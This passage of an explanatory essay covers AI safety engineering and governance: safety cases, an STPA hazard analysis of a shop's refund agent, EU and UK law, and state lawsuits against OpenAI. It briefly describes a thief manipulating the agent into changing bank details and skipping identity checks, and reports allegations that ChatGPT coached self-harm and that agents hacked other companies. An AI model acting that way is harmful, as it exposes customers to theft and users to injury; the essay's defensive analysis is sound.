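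Their example of why the use matters is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit how hard it can touch them. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance.

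Engineers would save a lot of work if they could certify a part once and use it anywhere. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 allows them to analyse a part "out of context" in this way, but McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor that a car maker might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle and each front wheel, or only at the rear. A motor that cuts out at one front wheel might pull the car sideways, while one that cuts out when driving the whole rear axle might only slow it down. The analysts had to consider every arrangement, which was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor.

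Downstream engineers often present their conclusions in a safety case, which argues that a system is safe enough for one particular use in stated conditions and backs each step with evidence. In many industries, a regulator reads it before approving the system. For a hospital's dosing tool, the main claim might be that no more than one dangerous dose in 1,000 reaches a patient. The evidence could include the model's error rate on the hospital's own cases, the share of planted errors that its pharmacists catch, and records showing that nurses weigh each patient. If the hospital later removed the second pharmacist, it would have to make the argument again, even though the model had not changed.

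Researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to general-purpose models. McDermid and colleagues discuss four kinds of argument from this work:

- The model is not capable of causing a catastrophe.
- Other safeguards would stop it.
- It could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended.
- A trustworthy AI adviser says that it is safe.

They are most sceptical of relying on an AI adviser, because two models with similar training may miss the same problems, a common-cause failure. They also doubt that anyone can show what a model is incapable of without understanding it much better. To make safety cases harder to pass, they suggest that a separate team of testers write an opposing "risk case" and that regulators read both.

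Engineers in downstream work may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while in upstream work, attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules sometimes succeed tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues point out that whether such a success rate is acceptable depends on the use. For example, a model that anyone can trick might be fine for suggesting recipes.

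They also propose connecting the two kinds of work by having developers tell downstream engineers how their models tend to fail, so that the engineers can work out what those failures could do in a particular place. For instance, models often do worse in conditions unlike their training, so an engineer taking a self-driving car from France to Germany would ask whether the road signs have the same meanings and sizes. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works on a large scale.

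### An agent that issues refunds

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one method for finding out what could go wrong in a particular deployment. It follows from the view that accidents come from inadequate control. Analysts work backwards from the losses they want to prevent.

Suppose an online shop wants an AI agent to deal with customers. The agent can issue refunds and edit customer records, including addresses and bank details. The shop's staff start by listing the losses:

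- A customer loses money.
- A customer is physically hurt, for example because a violent former partner finds out their new address.
- The shop loses money that it cannot recover.

They then list the hazards that could lead to these losses:

- The shop is about to pay a refund to the wrong person.
- Someone other than the customer can see or change the customer's record.
- The record contains wrong details.
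- The shop owes a customer money and is not paying it.

Next they draw a diagram of who controls what and what each can see. The agent sends commands to the payment system and the customer database. It sees the conversation and the record, but not who is typing. An employee approves large refunds and sees the amount, but not the conversation. Managers set the rules and see a monthly total.

The analysts then take each thing the agent can do and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four prompts for this.

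| | Issuing a refund | Editing a record |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not act when it should** | Leaves an honest customer unpaid | Leaves the old address in place after a customer moves |
| **Acts when it should not** | Pays for something nobody returned | Replaces a customer's bank details with a thief's |
| **Acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order** | Pays minutes after the bank details change | Changes the details while a refund is on its way |
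| **Stops too soon or continues too long** | Pays twice because the first confirmation was slow | Updates the order system but not the payment system |

For example, a thief who has a customer's password could log in and ask the shop's agent to update the bank account number, as customers often do. The thief could then ask for the refund on a television that the real customer has returned. The shop owes this refund, and the agent would carry out both requests correctly. It would pass a test of either action alone, but the customer's money would go to the thief.

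The analysts look for causes in each group of factors and turn them into requirements.

| | How it could happen | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | The agent does not see when the bank details last changed | The payment system holds refunds to new bank details for three days |
| **Technical** | A persuasive message gets the agent to skip the identity check | The database rejects new bank details without a code from the customer's phone |
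| **Human** | The employee approves 100 refunds an hour and looks only at the amounts | The employee sees recent changes to the record and has fewer cases to review |
| **Environmental** | The shop announces the change only to the new email address, which belongs to the thief | The shop also writes to the old address |
| **Environmental** | Managers reward fast refunds | Managers also count refunds that went to the wrong person |

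Both technical requirements work outside the model, so they would still protect the customer if the thief fooled the agent or an update made the agent easier to fool.

A requirement can also make another hazard worse. Suppose that each year 10,000 honest customers ask for a refund soon after changing banks, and 50 thieves try this trick. The three-day hold would delay 10,000 honest refunds to give 50 victims time to object. The shop could instead refund the card that paid for the item, but many of these customers will have closed that account. It might therefore hold only the larger refunds.

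STPA does not estimate how likely each event is, so the shop needs figures from elsewhere to decide which requirements are worth their cost. The list also depends on who helps write it. Someone who has left a violent partner might think of the danger in reading out an address sooner than a software engineer would. And the agent might do something nobody listed, such as issuing a gift card when the payment system holds a refund. Removing tools the agent doesn't need and limiting how much it can pay out in a day would reduce the damage from actions the analysts missed.

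### Who can best prevent the harm?

If a thief does get the money, the shop can blame the customer for a weak password and the developer for a model that was easy to trick. The developer can blame the shop for letting the agent change bank details. Each would be partly right, as car makers were when they blamed drivers. Blame may also fall on the person nearest the accident. After the Tempe crash, an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, while the car's operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

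Deirdre Mulligan, Nik Marda and Victor Zhenyi Wang want policymakers to begin with a harm, map everything that contributes to it, and act where they can best prevent it. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, argues against starting with a model's dangerous ability and imagining how it might cause harm, because this tends to lead back to changing the model. Each company may then reduce the hazards of its own component while the total harm stays the same.

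They compare this with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The levees' failure led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the deaths.

The essay's longest example is sexual images made or shared without the subject's consent. A company that assembles training data can remove such images once, for every model that uses the data. Developers can block them in a model's output, payment companies can refuse to serve sites that sell them, and search engines can stop listing them. Organisations that work with victims know which images to look for. Several companies promised steps like these in 2024, but the essay gives no figures on whether the abuse declined, so its case for acting in several places rests only on who has the access and knowledge to help.

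This resembles the principle of the least cost avoider, but Mulligan and colleagues consider a party's independence and whether it represents the people at risk, as well as its costs and expertise. A developer may be able to find a fault more cheaply than anyone else and still have a financial reason not to look. They therefore want outside experts to help decide which risks to reduce and how. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, similarly advise identifying the harm and the party best placed to prevent it, but warn that almost every choice involves difficult trade-offs.

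The essay also takes from car law the idea that manufacturers must plan for "ordinary abuse" of their products, even if a contract or the law forbids such use. Just as a car maker knows that some drivers will speed, a chatbot company knows that some people will ask about chest pain instead of calling an ambulance, whatever its terms of service say. Mulligan and colleagues give the example of users who hold very long conversations.

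A reasonable duty to plan for foreseeable misuse would require a company to reduce harm where it could do so without blocking too much legitimate use. As the phishing example shows, the duty can't require the company to prevent all such misuse.

### Providers and deployers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have someone develop it, and supply it under their own name. Deployers use it in their work. The Act does not treat private users, such as the parent of the feverish child, as deployers. The table lists some of the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess students.

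| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Analyses intended use and foreseeable misuse | Follows the instructions and stops using a system that appears dangerous |
| **Data** | Checks the data for training and testing | Makes sure that the data it enters suit the purpose |
| **Human oversight** | Designs the system so that people can understand and stop it | Appoints people with the skill, training and authority to do so |
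| **Records** | Builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs for at least six months |
| **After release** | Monitors performance and reports serious incidents | Monitors use and tells the provider about problems |

This is based on the ideas that each party should handle what it can see and control, and that a supervisor needs authority as well as skill. But some problems don't fit in just one column. If a hospital enters the wrong weight for a patient, it has used bad data, but the provider could have designed the system to flag a weight that is implausible for the patient's age.

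A deployer can also become a provider. If a recruitment agency uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it has given the system a high-risk purpose and generally takes on the provider's duties. The agency then can't leave those duties to a developer that never intended the chatbot for that use, but it may lack the information about the model needed to fulfil them.

As of December 2026, these duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Most of the rules for stand-alone systems had been due in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside other products.

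Other parts of the Act already apply, including duties for developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. Since 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or images of child sexual abuse. An app like the one in Almendralejo would now fall under this ban, so the law can stop the supplier instead of relying on teenagers not to misuse the product.

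The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, since customer-service chatbots are among the uses with few or no obligations. Data-protection law would still cover the customers' addresses and bank details. But the Act would not require the shop to do a hazard analysis like the one above, even though its agent can pay out money and reveal where someone lives.

### Moving responsibility away from the driver

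Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers only one kind of deployment, so it can be more definite. The government can authorise a vehicle to drive itself in stated places and circumstances, which are much like an operational design domain. A company must then take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. While the vehicle is driving itself, the person in the driving seat generally cannot be prosecuted for offences such as speeding or going through a red light.

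That person still has some duties, such as making sure the car is insured and taking over when it gives proper notice. An earlier law, from 2018, generally requires the insurer to pay the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. An injured pedestrian therefore does not have to work out whether the software, a sensor or a missed repair caused the crash.

The protection does not cover driver-assistance systems like Tesla's Autopilot. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a system in a way likely to make people think the car can drive itself. The British government planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, so drivers probably cannot rely on its protection yet.

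This approach works best when the machine takes over at a clear moment. A car can record when its self-driving feature was on. When a pharmacist and a dosing tool both contribute to a decision, no such record can show which of them was in charge. Insurance that pays the patient before anyone settles that question could still be useful there.

### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

US states have started asking courts to hold a chatbot company responsible. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona also alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from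 sharing personal matters with their parents. The suits also cover agents, accusing OpenAI of creating models that hacked into other companies.

The states argue that these harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests ChatGPT. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also called for industry-wide policies.

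OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may have happened before then. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended. The outcome of the suits could therefore depend partly on which version people were using, which is one reason to record versions in test reports.

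A claim of deception depends largely on what OpenAI told the public, so the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Florida's earlier suit, from June, also claims negligence and breaches of product-liability law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Those claims usually require a link between the product and the injury, and courts often ask whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. An injury can depend on the conduct of several parties, so a company does not escape responsibility merely because someone else could also have prevented the harm.

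Lawsuits can change products, but they can take years. A large group of states sued Meta in 2023, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram in a settlement with nearly every state. A lawsuit also requires an injury or a false promise, whereas the shop can look for the thief's trick before anyone loses money.

### The cost of assessing every use

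Assessing safety in advance takes time and skilled people. Engineers do most traditional safety analysis by hand, according to McDermid and colleagues, who consider this impossible at the scale and speed at which people are adopting general-purpose AI.

Suppose that 10,000 organisations use the same model and that a full assessment takes 30 working days. Together they would need 300,000 days, or about 1,360 years of one person's work. If 95% of them had low-risk uses and could spend one day on a shared checklist instead, the total would fall to 24,500 days, or about 111 years. The saving depends on sorting the uses correctly. For example, a refund agent could be wrongly classed as low-risk if nobody considers how a violent former partner might use it.

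Checking the models themselves is a smaller job, because there are far fewer of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an estimate that public auditing of advanced models could take hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU. Mulligan and colleagues also want shared testing facilities, because small businesses and local governments can't each build their own. They would have a deployer assess only its own use of the system, so the shop would assess refunds and customer records but not biological weapons.

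Delaying a good tool can also lead to avoidable injuries and deaths. Suppose that a medical tool would prevent 40 injuries a year and cause 10. Delaying it six months for an assessment would result in a net 15 additional injuries. If the assessment led to a repair that halved the injuries the tool causes, the repair would prevent 5 injuries a year and make up for the delay after three years of use. But nobody knows in advance whether a tool will do more good than harm. If this one would instead cause 40 injuries a year and prevent 10, the six-month delay would avoid a net 15 injuries, and cancelling the tool would avoid 30 in every later year.

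The EU made a choice of this kind when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, the delay was meant to ensure that the standards and other support companies need would be ready. Companies are less likely to waste money guessing what the rules require, but people whose job applications are ranked by an AI system must wait 16 months longer for the protections.

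Organisations can reduce the delay by starting small, and Weidinger and colleagues list staged releases and pilot studies among the ways to test systemic impact. Some of the assessment has to happen during use, since Penda discovered that its tool was too slow only when clinicians used it with patients. The shop could begin by having its agent suggest refunds and changes to records while employees carry them out, so the agent could not itself pay a thief. After a few thousand cases, the shop would know how often the agent and employees disagreed and which had been right.
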